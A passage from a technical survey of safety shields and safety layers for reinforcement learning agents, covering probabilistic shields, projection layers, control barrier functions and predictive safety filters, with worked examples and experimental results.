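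For ν = 0.5, the environment starts with a coin toss that sends the agent into a left room or a right room. In each room, the agent can take a careful action, which is harmless, or a reckless one, which always causes an accident. An agent that is reckless in only one room, whether the left or the right, has an accident half the time, which is just within the limit. An agent that is reckless in both rooms always has an accident.

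Suppose a shield has both properties, and an agent in the left room proposes the reckless action. If the shield blocks it, the shield also interferes with the agent that is reckless only on the left, because that agent's history up to this point is identical. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the reckless action in the right room, or the agent that is reckless in both rooms would always have an accident. But then it interferes with the agent that is reckless only on the right. Both of these agents have safe policies, so in either case the shield is not strongly permissive, which contradicts the assumption.

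The limit on risk applies across all the runs that could have happened, but the shield observes only one of them. If the agent enters the left of two rooms, for example, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the right one. A classical shield doesn't need this information, because its limit is zero and every run must therefore be safe on its own.

The difficulty disappears if the agent has to commit itself before the coin toss. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chooses an action together with a *violation budget* v(s′) for each possible next state, which is the probability of a violation it may still cause from there. If its current budget is y and the transition probabilities are known, the shield accepts the choice when

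$$\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, v(s') \le y$$

A state's budget may not be lower than the least risk achievable from that state. In the example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to either the left or the right room and 0 to the other, since these average 0.5, and it may then be reckless only in the room assigned 1. The paper proves that every policy within these budgets is safe and, under some technical conditions, that the shield excludes no safe policy. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, because Heck and colleagues consider agents that propose only their current action. However, the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act, and the paper's implementation relies on a heuristic for this.

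### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Without such budgets, a shield must make an assumption about what the agent would do in situations this run never reaches. Heck and colleagues study two extreme assumptions.

The *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken, called the *incurred risk*. For a history h of t steps and a proposed choice d_{t+1}, this is

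$$\text{irisk}(h,d_{t+1}) = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h|_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

where Pr(h|_k) is the probability of the first k steps of the history, and Q_min for a random choice is the average over its actions. The shield allows a choice as long as the total stays at or below ν − V_min(s_0), the difference between the limit and the lowest achievable risk at the start.

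In the three-stage example with a limit of 20%, this allowance is 0.1. A risky action in the first stage uses 0.09 of it. The agent survives to the second stage with probability 0.9, so a second risky action would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. This would bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks the second action. In the two-room example, however, the optimistic shield fails. The allowance is 0.5, and being reckless in the left room uses exactly 0.5, because the agent gets there half the time. The same calculation allows the agent to be reckless in the right room, so it always has an accident.

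The *pessimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It adds up how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous policy. The formula has the same form, with the highest possible risks V_max and Q_max in place of the lowest and the subtraction reversed:

$$\text{isafety}(h,d_{t+1}) = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h|_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k,d_{k+1})\big)$$

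The shield permits a choice outside the lowest-risk actions only once this total has reached V_max(s_0) − ν.

In the three-stage example, the highest possible risk is 27.1%, and the agent has to lower it by 7.1 percentage points. A risky first action doesn't lower it, so the shield replaces that action with the careful one. This lowers the highest possible risk by 8.1 points, to 19%, so the agent may take a risky action in the second stage. In the two rooms, the agent has no chance to lower the highest possible risk beforehand, so the shield permits only the careful action in each.

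The optimistic shield is strongly permissive but only *weakly safe*, meaning that the applied choices along any single run could have come from some safe policy. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but only *weakly permissive*, meaning that it intervenes only if the proposals so far could have come from an unsafe policy. For any δ strictly between 0 and 1, the δ-shield does not meet even these weaker conditions in some environments.

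### Building a shield from the agent's own behaviour

The pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary. In the two-room example, a shield could allow recklessness on the left and forbid it on the right, and the total risk would still be 50%. It could also divide the risk, allowing the reckless action with probability at most p on the left and at most 1 − p on the right. Heck and colleagues call such a shield *saturated*, meaning that it is strongly safe but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. They prove that a saturated shield always exists, and there are usually many, but they have no general algorithm for computing one.

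The *offline* construction starts with a shield that allows only the lowest-risk actions and works through a log of situations and choices, for example from earlier runs of the agent. For each entry, it adds the logged choice, and the choices that led up to it, to those the shield allows. It then calculates the highest risk any policy could reach using the allowed choices. If this risk is within the limit ν, the construction keeps the new entry, and otherwise it discards it. In the two-room example, if the log starts with recklessness on the left, the construction accepts that entry. It rejects a later entry for recklessness on the right because adding it would raise the highest risk to 100%.

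Every shield along the way is strongly safe, and its decisions on the logged entries match those of some saturated shield. But those decisions depend on the order of the log. If the right room had come first, the shield would have allowed recklessness there instead. An early entry of little use to the agent can therefore use up the allowed risk and leave too little for a more valuable entry later.

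The *online* construction doesn't need a log. The agent runs behind the current shield for one episode, and the construction then tries to add the choices the agent proposed to those the shield allows. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice at first but can allow it from the next episode on.

Updating the shield in the middle of an episode would avoid this delay, but Heck and colleagues prove that it can be unsafe. Suppose the agent is reckless in both rooms and the shield starts out strict. Once the coin sends the agent to one room, the update allows recklessness there, which is safe if the shield stays strict in the other room. Each possible run therefore ends with a safe shield, but the agent has an accident whichever room it enters. Waiting until the next episode prevents this because the rules for both rooms are then fixed before the toss.

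### How much the new shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated environments: a slippery corridor with a pit (15 states), a power management problem in which a device has to serve requests before its battery runs out (797 states), and two drone deliveries (1,859 and about 87,000 states). In each, they tried a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. The risk limits ranged from 1% to 20%, and episodes lasted 50 steps. The offline shields used a log of a million steps.

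The table gives the results for the greedy agent with a risk limit of 20%. In each cell, the first number is the probability of reaching a bad state and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged. The *memoryless* shield is an offline shield that uses only the current state.

| Environment | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
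|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0% / 2.0% | 12.5% / 73.5% | 12.5% / 93.6% | 12.5% / 96.8% | 12.5% / 73.5% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% / 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 6.2% / 87.0% | 9.7% / 90.8% | 15.5% / 92.4% |
| Small drone | 24.0% | 0% / 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 53.8% | 20.0% / 65.6% | 5.4% / 23.9% |
| Large drone | 91.2% | 0% / 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 19.7% / 73.3% | 20.0% / 74.3% | 0% / 16.0% |

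The classical shield changed 98% of the greedy agent's choices in the corridor and 84% in the large drone environment. The additive δ-shield exceeded the risk limit in two of the four environments, where it changed none of the agent's choices. In the large drone environment, it kept within the limit and interfered less than any of the new shields, but its rule does not guarantee this. The online and offline shields always kept the risk within the limit and left far more choices unchanged than the classical shield did. The online shield did almost as well as the offline one, although it started without any data.

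The new shields still blocked some choices needlessly. In the corridor, the greedy agent's risk of 12.5% was already within the limit, but the offline shield changed about 3% of its choices. A tight limit also left little room for improvement. With a limit of 5% in the corridor, the greedy agent kept only 2% of its choices under every guaranteed shield, and with a limit of 10% it kept about 20% under the online and offline shields. With the random agent in the small drone environment, the offline shield was no more permissive than the classical one at any limit, probably because an agent acting at random seldom repeats a history, so information from one run rarely applies to the next. The memoryless shield left 81% of choices unchanged here at the 20% limit, compared with 72% for the offline shield.

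The optimistic and pessimistic shields were of little practical use. The pessimistic shield behaved almost exactly like the classical one. The optimistic shield allowed nearly every action, and the random agent in the corridor reached a bad state about 73% of the time even though the limit was 5%. The ordinary δ-shield also matched the classical shield, because every environment contained a policy with zero risk.

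In most cases, the offline shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps. They used at most several hundred megabytes of memory and answered queries fast enough for these simulations. All of the guarantees assume that the designer knows the exact transition probabilities.

### When the probabilities are estimates

Engineers seldom know these probabilities exactly. An early approach was to learn the model during training. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) assumes no prior knowledge of the system. Its method records the agent's actions and their results, and builds an automaton consistent with these records. The automaton treats situations as the same if they appear to lead to similar results, so the shield can block an action that resembles one that caused harm earlier. The standard algorithm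 often labelled safe actions as unsafe early in training, so Waga and colleagues merge situations only when a long enough stretch of experience supports it. To avoid the same problem, their shield also allows actions that the agent has never tried.

In experiments, the shield significantly reduced the number of undesired events during training. But it provides no confidence level and no limit on risk. Because it allows unfamiliar actions, it can't prevent an accident unlike anything in the records.

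*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee by working with a set of models. It samples the outcomes of each action in each state and computes an interval for every transition probability. The shield then applies the budget rule to the worst probabilities within these intervals, so the worst-case average of the next budgets must stay within the current budget. If each interval misses the true value with probability at most τ, and the model has ψ transitions, then all the intervals contain their true values with probability at least 1 − ψτ. The experiments used an overall confidence of 95%.

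The guarantee therefore contains two probabilities. With 95% confidence, the true model lies within the intervals. If it does, every policy that follows the shield violates the safety rule with probability at most p, the limit chosen by the designer; otherwise, the guarantee does not apply. With p = 1%, the overall chance of a violation could be as high as 6%, and 5 percentage points of that come from the chance that the data are misleading.

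A designer cannot tell from samples alone that a transition is impossible, because a very rare one may not have occurred yet. The designer must therefore know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including dangerous ones. The researchers took these samples from a simulator. Collecting them on a real machine could cause the accidents that the shield is meant to prevent.

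The paper tested the method on two versions each of a media streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and *Pacman*, with 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The robust shields met the safety limit throughout. A shield that treated the most likely probabilities as exact often failed to meet it with small and moderate samples, even where its agent earned high rewards. With few samples, the robust shields were cautious and their agents earned less, and in a slippery version of *Pacman* the intervals were too wide to build any shield that met the limit. As the samples grew, the rewards approached those earned with a shield built from the true probabilities. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, repeated for three random seeds, which is too few to measure rare violations, so the case for safety rests mainly on the proof.

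Sometimes an engineer has only a fixed set of records and cannot collect more. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield for this situation. They also compute an interval for each transition probability, using a simple formula for its half-width:

$$\eta_T = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

Here N is the number of times the records show that action taken in that state, and δ_T is the allowed probability that the interval for that transition is wrong. All the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − δ_I, where δ_I is the sum of the δ_T over all transitions.

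For example, in a model with 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, the interval for an action with 1,000 recorded uses has a half-width of about 7 percentage points. Even if none of those uses led into a pit, the shield may have to allow for a 7% chance that the next one will. The interval formula in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper limit of about 1% for the same data. Galesloot and colleagues chose their formula for its simplicity and note that tighter intervals may be possible.

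Their shield takes the worst model within the intervals and calculates the highest probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. It allows an action only if this probability meets a threshold. The designer must supply the unsafe states, the target states and the list of possible transitions, but not the transition probabilities. To keep the computation manageable, the shield ignores risks that the agent has already taken. The threshold therefore applies afresh in each state, so small risks can add up over a journey, as they do with a δ-shield, even if every interval is correct.

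Galesloot and colleagues use the shield while computing a policy, before it runs. They combine it with *safe policy improvement*, which seeks a policy that is, with high probability, at least nearly as good as the one that produced the records. Their version keeps the old policy's behaviour wherever the records contain too few examples. The guarantee is only relative to the old policy's performance, so if that policy was unsafe, the new one may be too. On four benchmarks, adding the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when there was little data.

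## Safety layers for continuous actions

### The nearest acceptable action

The shields described so far choose from a finite list of actions. Steering angles, motor forces and brake pressures vary continuously, so a shield cannot test them one by one. Instead, a safety layer uses constraints to define a region of acceptable actions. It then projects the proposed action onto that region, meaning it applies the closest acceptable action. If the proposed action is already in the region, the layer leaves it unchanged.

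Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built such a layer for physical systems like robots and data-centre cooling. Each constraint concerns a measurable quantity, such as a temperature or the nearness of a wall, which they call a safety signal. Signal i has the value c̄_i(s) in state s and must not exceed its limit C_i. To predict how an action a will change the signal, they use a model that is linear in the action:

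$$\bar{c}_i(s') \approx \bar{c}_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a$$

The vector g_i(s) describes how strongly each component of the action raises the signal. A small neural network computes it from the state, after training on records of single steps. The layer then solves

$$\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\|a - \mu(s)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{c}_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a \le C_i \;\text{ for all } i$$

where μ(s) is the proposed action.

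With a single constraint, no solver is necessary. If the proposal breaks the constraint, the closest acceptable action lies on the line where the predicted signal equals the limit. The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, which here means moving along g. The applied action is therefore a* = μ − λg for some positive number λ. Putting this into c̄ + gᵀa = C and solving for λ gives

$$\lambda = \left[\frac{g^\top \mu + \bar{c} - C}{g^\top g}\right]^+, \qquad a^* = \mu - \lambda g$$

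The plus sign means that negative values become zero, which covers proposals that already meet the constraint.

Suppose a signal stands at 0.8, its limit is 1, and g = (0.5, 0), so only the first component of the action affects the signal. The agent proposes (1, 0.3). The model predicts a signal of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which is 0.3 above the limit. Since gᵀg = 0.25, λ is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. The layer subtracts 1.2 × (0.5, 0) = (0.6, 0) and applies (0.4, 0.3), for which the predicted signal is 1. The second component stays the same because changing it would not lower the signal.

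With several constraints, Dalal and colleagues compute λ for each one and correct only for the largest. They assume that at most one constraint is *active*, meaning that it stops the corrected action from lying closer to the proposal. This can fail in a corner, where two constraints meet. Suppose a second signal is at 0.9, also with a limit of 1, and has g = (0, 0.5). The correct action is (0.4, 0.2), where both constraints are active. The formula gives λ values of 1.2 and 0.2, corrects only for the first signal and returns (0.4, 0.3), which would take the second signal to 1.05. Corners caused no trouble in their experiments, and they suggest merging constraints that could be active together, for example by using the distance to the nearer of two walls.

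Picking the largest λ can also go wrong when only one constraint is active. If the second signal is at 0.6 and has g = (2, 0), the right corrected action is (0.2, 0.3), determined by the second constraint alone. But its λ is 0.4, so the formula again corrects for the first signal and returns (0.4, 0.3), which raises the second signal to 1.4. Comparing λ‖g‖, the distance each correction moves the action, would pick the right constraint.

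### Zero violations, with a margin

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each. In two, the agent set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a target without leaving a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it fired the engines of a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching the walls. With the layer, no evaluation episode in any run ended in a violation. They also tried penalising the agent for coming within a set distance of the boundary, but all six distances they tested left a substantial number of violations. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls and starting again.

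These results cover only the period after the layer was in place. To train the layer's model, Dalal and colleagues first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and many of these episodes could end in a violation. On a real machine, they would rely on existing logs and on a conservative controller that takes over near the limits.

The layer also needed a margin. The ball could move between 0 and 1, but the layer's limits were 0.1 and 0.9. The spaceship's margin was 0.05, in a corridor of width 1. One reason is that the linear model predicts no change in the signal when the proposed action is zero, yet a spaceship with its engines off can drift into a wall. The margin gives the layer a few steps to push the spaceship back.

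### When no acceptable action is left

No fixed margin is wide enough for every speed. Suppose the car on the cliff road can now change its speed by any amount between −1 and 1 per step. A layer with a perfect one-step model requires only that the car still be on the road after the next step. From 12 lengths at speed 4, the agent proposes +1 and then 0. The layer passes both, which leaves the car 2 lengths from the edge at speed 5. To stay on the road for another step, the car would have to slow to less than 2, which takes an action below −3. The lowest possible action is −1, so no action is acceptable. The closed-form formula doesn't limit the action, so it would return a value near −3 and the car would still go over.

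Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible in general to guarantee that constraints hold at every step, because some actions have long-term effects. They restrict their method to systems in which adjusting one or a few actions is enough.

For other systems, the constraint has to describe whether the machine can still recover, as a shield's safe set does. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) compares three ways to represent this set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the set explicitly, a control barrier function describes it with a formula, and a predictive safety filter leaves it implicit and searches for a safe plan at each step. The computation for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the method to small systems.

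### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h assigns each state a number that is positive inside a chosen set C, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If h never falls below zero, the system never leaves C, and control theorists call C *invariant*. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to Nagumo's theorem from the 1940s, which states that C is invariant if and only if h does not decrease anywhere on the boundary.

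A barrier function extends this condition to the inside of C, so that the system slows its approach before it arrives at the boundary. The theory describes motion in continuous time as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the drift of the state x, u is the action and g(x)u is the action's effect. The rate at which h changes is then L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u, with one term for the drift and one for the action. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available action satisfies

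$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a constant times h. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as h does, and at the boundary h may not fall at all.

Ames and colleagues state that any sufficiently smooth controller that always meets this condition keeps C invariant, as long as the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. Such a controller also brings the system back towards C if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. A shield based on a safety game gives no guarantee in that situation.

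The corresponding safety layer solves

$$\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - k(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

where k(x) is the proposed action. This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. With one constraint and no limits on the action, the solution is the same kind of projection as in Dalal and colleagues' layer. What has changed is the constraint, which now takes the machine's ability to recover into account.

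For the car, let d be the distance to the edge, v the speed and u the acceleration, between −1 and 1. In continuous time, the car needs v²/2 lengths to stop, so a suitable function is h = d − v²/2, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Its rate of change is −v(1 + u). Under full braking this is zero, so full braking meets the condition everywhere in C. If α(h) = κh, the condition becomes

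$$u \le \frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1$$

At 12 lengths and speed 4, h is 4 and the limit is κ − 1. The car may accelerate as hard as it can with κ = 2, may coast with κ = 1, and must brake at half strength with κ = 0.5. All three settings keep the car on the road, but the safety layer intervenes earlier when κ is smaller.

Finding h is the difficult part. For example, h = d fails because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the action, so the quadratic program cannot satisfy the constraint by changing the action. For such cases, Ames and colleagues describe *exponential* barrier functions, which also constrain higher derivatives of h, up to the first one that contains the action.

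When the machine's actions are limited, another construction starts from a fixed evasive manoeuvre β, such as braking hard. Let ρ measure how far a state is from breaking the rules, and let φ_β(τ, x) be the state after the machine has followed β for a time τ. Then

$$h(x) = \inf_{\tau \ge 0} \rho(\phi_\beta(\tau, x))$$

is the smallest margin that occurs during the manoeuvre. Under mild conditions it is a control barrier function. For the car, taking ρ as the distance to the edge and β as full braking gives exactly d − v²/2. On more complicated machines, the formula may have no simple solution. The designer can simulate the manoeuvre instead, but the quadratic program also needs the gradient of h, which becomes expensive to approximate as the number of state variables grows.

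The definition guarantees an acceptable action in every state only if the function meets it within the machine's limits. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that quadratic programs can have no solution when safety constraints conflict with actuator limits. They derive tests that rule this out in advance for linear systems. Designers can also add the task goal to the program, as Ames, Xu, Grizzle and Tabuada (2016) did for cars in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. The usual version relaxes the task goal when it conflicts with the barrier condition, which is always strictly enforced.

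### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter does not need a formula for the whole safe set. It needs a small *terminal set* in which safety is easy to maintain, and it plans a route there at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed such a filter for nonlinear systems with learned models. Given the current state x(k) and the proposal u_L, the filter looks for N actions that solve

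$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \;& \|u_L - u_0\| \\
\text{subject to } \;& x_0 = x(k), \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \\
& x_i \in \mathbb{X}, \quad u_i \in \mathbb{U}, \quad x_N \in \mathcal{S}
\end{aligned}
$$

where 𝕏 and 𝕌 contain the allowed states and actions, f is the model and 𝒮 is the terminal set. The filter applies only the first action and plans again at the next step. The other actions form a *backup trajectory*, which proves that the first one leaves a way out.

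Suppose the car from the earlier example, which moves in steps, must stay at least 1 length from the edge. The terminal set contains the states in which the car is stationary, and the horizon N is 6 steps. At 12 lengths from the edge and speed 4, the agent proposes +1, after which the car could not stop in time. The filter reduces the action to +0.2 and plans to brake afterward, giving speeds of 4.2, 3.2, 2.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0. The car would stop exactly 1 length from the edge. With N = 5, the car would have to stop one step sooner, so the filter would allow no acceleration. With N = 3, the filter would find no solution because the car could not stop within the plan. A longer horizon therefore makes up for a small terminal set, but each plan takes more computation.

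A filter is *recursively feasible* if a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. Suppose the car has just applied +0.2. The five remaining actions still bring it to a standstill, and adding a sixth that keeps it there gives a complete new plan. A better plan may exist for the agent's next proposal, but this one is always available, and the same argument applies at every later step. The argument requires an invariant terminal set, so that the extra action exists, and a model that predicts the next state correctly.

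Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow terminal sets that the system may leave for a while, as long as a known controller that starts there never breaks a constraint. The extra action may then be missing, so the problem with N actions may have no solution. In that case the filter plans N − 1 actions, for which the rest of the previous plan is a solution, then N − 2, and so on. If it still has no N-action plan when this countdown ends, the system is in the terminal set and the known controller takes over. This literature usually calls such a fallback controller a backup controller. An earlier method for linear systems, *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), follows the stored backup plan when it cannot find a new one. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) instead computes a feedback controller that returns a linear system to its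 safe set within N steps, despite any disturbances within known bounds.

When the model contains errors, the real system drifts away from the plan, so the old plan may no longer work. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits for later steps. At step i, the plan must stay below a fraction 1 − ε_i of each limit, where

$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\,\frac{1 - \sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1 - \sqrt{\rho}}$$

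Here ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback can correct a deviation. The filter also plans only through states and actions where the model's uncertainty is low enough. For any ε above zero, there is provably an error bound small enough for the filter to keep the system safe with a chosen probability, as long as a plan exists at the start. The proof does not give a value for this bound.

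They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging straight down to standing upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185 degrees. The terminal set was a region near the bottom where doing nothing was safe. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, values they chose by simulation, the constraints tighten by 2% at the first predicted step and by about 38% at the twentieth and last. After eight episodes, the agent could swing the pendulum up and had broken no constraints. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the constraints.

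### Recovery under a Gaussian process model

Model predictive shielding is a simpler relative of this filter. Instead of searching for a plan, it simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup controller, and allows the action if the simulated machine ends up safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends this idea to systems whose dynamics the agent has to learn. The dynamics are modeled with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean and a variance, with larger variance where data are scarce.

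The shield uses the model to simulate the proposed action from the current state, followed by N steps of the backup controller. At each step, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield accepts the proposal if every ellipsoid lies within the allowed states and the last one also lies within an invariant set, where the backup controller can keep the system forever. Otherwise, it applies the backup controller's action instead. A larger N makes the shield more permissive because the backup controller has more time to return the system to the invariant set.

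Each check may fail with a small probability ε_t, and the total risk is at most the sum of these probabilities. With ε_t = 0.0001 over 1,000 steps, the chance of no violation is at least 90%. This bound holds only if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate and the states are distributed approximately as the bell curve the method uses. The designer must also supply the backup controller and its invariant set, which requires some knowledge of the dynamics even though the agent learns the rest.

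Goodall and Belardinelli tested their shield on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. At the end of training, its measured safety probability was 1 on every task, but violations occurred early on, before the model was well calibrated. Two methods that limit only the expected cost often got higher returns by taking risks. On a task in which a cart must balance a pole while moving at a target speed, one of them had a return of 152 and a safety probability of 0.98, while the shielded agent's return was about 31. Two earlier shields that used the exact dynamics also had perfect safety. The new shield matched or beat their returns on most tasks, even though they had the advantage of running without noise.

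In the test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the backup controller was weak and the shield intervened at every one of the 1,000 steps. The guarantee held because the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so, but nothing for moving forward.

Switching to an existing, trusted policy can also keep the total cost of an episode within a budget. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) pessimistically estimates the future cost if the agent takes its proposed action and then hands over to the trusted policy. If this estimate plus the cost so far reaches the budget, the trusted policy acts instead. For example, with a budget of 5, a past cost of 3 and an estimate of 2.5, the method switches. If its learned models are well calibrated, every training episode stays within the budget with a chosen probability.

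### Margins from past prediction errors

Friction, mass or gravity may differ between deployments, so a model that was accurate in training can become wrong. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) updates the shield's model while the robot runs. The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of fixed functions trained in advance, so the shield only has to recalculate the weights from recent steps by solving a small least-squares problem.

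The safety margin comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. With 99 past errors and an allowed failure rate of 2%, the bound is the 98th smallest error. The bound is valid if past and future errors are interchangeable, but they may not be for a robot on a changing surface. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the bound as errors arrive.

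If the robot is too far from any hazard for a single action to cause a violation, the policy acts freely. Otherwise, the shield draws several candidate actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and subtracts the error margin from the predicted distance to danger. It then picks at random among the safest candidates that pass. The shield can therefore replace an action that was already acceptable, so its correction is not minimal. If no candidate passes, the shield applies the least dangerous one, because it has no backup controller.

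The guarantee concerns the long-run share of steps with a violation, which is at most

$$\delta + \bar{\varepsilon}(1 - \delta)$$

where δ is the failure rate of the error bound and ε̄ covers the steps at which the shield finds no safe candidate. With δ = 2% and ε̄ = 0, the limit is 2%, or 20 steps in every 1,000. If ε̄ is 10%, the limit rises to about 12%. The theorem says only that ε̄ lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and at 1 the limit is 100%. Its value therefore depends on how often a safe action exists and whether the shield samples it. The shield usually looks one or two steps ahead, so it can also enter states from which no action is safe.

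Kwon and colleagues trained two kinds of simulated robot on four tasks, including driving to a goal and pushing an object. They tested the robots with more obstacles and with values of gravity, friction and other parameters outside the training range. Their method, which combined the shield with a training objective that discourages unsafe actions, had the best overall balance of return and violations, even though the competing methods were given the true values of the hidden parameters. It reduced violations but did not eliminate them, and each result is based on three training runs.

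### A filter for a robot that follows instructions

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Unlike in the previous examples, the instruction determines what counts as an obstacle. If the robot has to pick up a cup, the filter must let the arm touch the cup but keep it away from everything else.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, take this information from the model itself. Such models contain many attention heads, components that give more weight to some parts of an image than to others. Park and colleagues found one whose weights reliably indicate which object the robot is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, reads these weights at every step and treats all other objects as obstacles. If the weights do not single out one object, it treats every object as an obstacle.

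KNOWS represents the robot's gripper and each object as an ellipsoid. A function h measures the gap between the gripper and an obstacle, and the filter uses a version of the barrier condition for separate time steps:

$$h(t+1) \ge (1 - \gamma)\,h(t)$$

With γ = 0.2, for example, the gap may shrink by at most a fifth in one step. A quadratic program finds the smallest change to the proposed movement that meets this condition for every obstacle. If the program has no solution, the robot stops.

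The tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles near the robot's path. The comparison filter received the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. The table shows averages over four groups of tasks, in per cent of episodes. *Safe success* means the robot completed the task without a collision.

| Filter | Collisions, fixed obstacles | Safe success, fixed obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Safe success, moving obstacles |
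|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 15.8 | 76.3 | 21.4 |
| Position from the start only | 20.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 | 25.5 |
| KNOWS | 27.4 | 56.8 | 26.9 | 55.8 |

With moving obstacles, the comparison filter was little better than no filter, and updating the obstacles' positions cut collisions by more than half. But the robot still hit something in about a quarter of episodes. Park and colleagues give several reasons. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow or upper arm can collide. Camera errors can put an ellipsoid in the wrong place, and a separate controller carries out the movements imperfectly. They also simplified the test for whether two ellipsoids overlap, and describe the result as a practical margin, not a formal certificate. Stopping is not always safe either, since a moving obstacle can hit a stationary robot.

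### What projection does to learning

Park and colleagues leave the robot's policy as it is, but many safety layers operate while the agent is still learning. In the example with g = (0.5, 0), the layer turns (0.5, 0.3), (1, 0.3) and (20, 0.3) all into (0.4, 0.3). These proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one closest to the limit.

Agents with continuous actions usually learn from gradients, which describe how the score would change if the proposal changed slightly. If the learning algorithm takes the layer into account, it needs the derivative of the applied action with respect to the proposal. When one constraint is active, this is

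$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial \mu} = I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g}$$

where I is the identity matrix. For g = (0.5, 0), the result is a matrix that keeps the second component and sets the first to zero. The agent can still improve the second component, but its gradient for the first has vanished. With as many independent active constraints as action components, the whole gradient vanishes.

An algorithm that ignores the layer may instead update the policy in the wrong direction. Many algorithms, including the one that Dalal and colleagues used, learn an estimate of each action's value and adjust the policy to increase that estimate. If the estimate comes only from applied actions, it is based on no data for first components above 0.4 in this state. But the policy proposes 1, so the update relies on a guess about the estimate's slope there. Crediting rewards to applied actions, as the work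 on discrete shields recommends, does not remove this bias. Crediting them to the proposals gives correct values for the agent and layer together, but these values are flat beyond the limit.

In either case, the policy can come to depend on the layer. To check for this, Goodall and Belardinelli regularly ran their learned policy without its shield. At the end of training, the policy was still unsafe by itself, although the shielded system had no violations. Dalal and colleagues saw a more encouraging trend in recordings of one spaceship task, where the layer corrected the agent less often as training went on, but the agent might still have been unsafe without the layer.

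One remedy is to penalise the size of the correction by subtracting (β/2)‖μ − a*‖² from the score, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's gradient pulls the proposal back towards the limit. In the example, this pull is β × (0.6, 0), which acts on the component whose gradient had vanished. If a policy never needs correcting, the penalty is zero and its score does not change.

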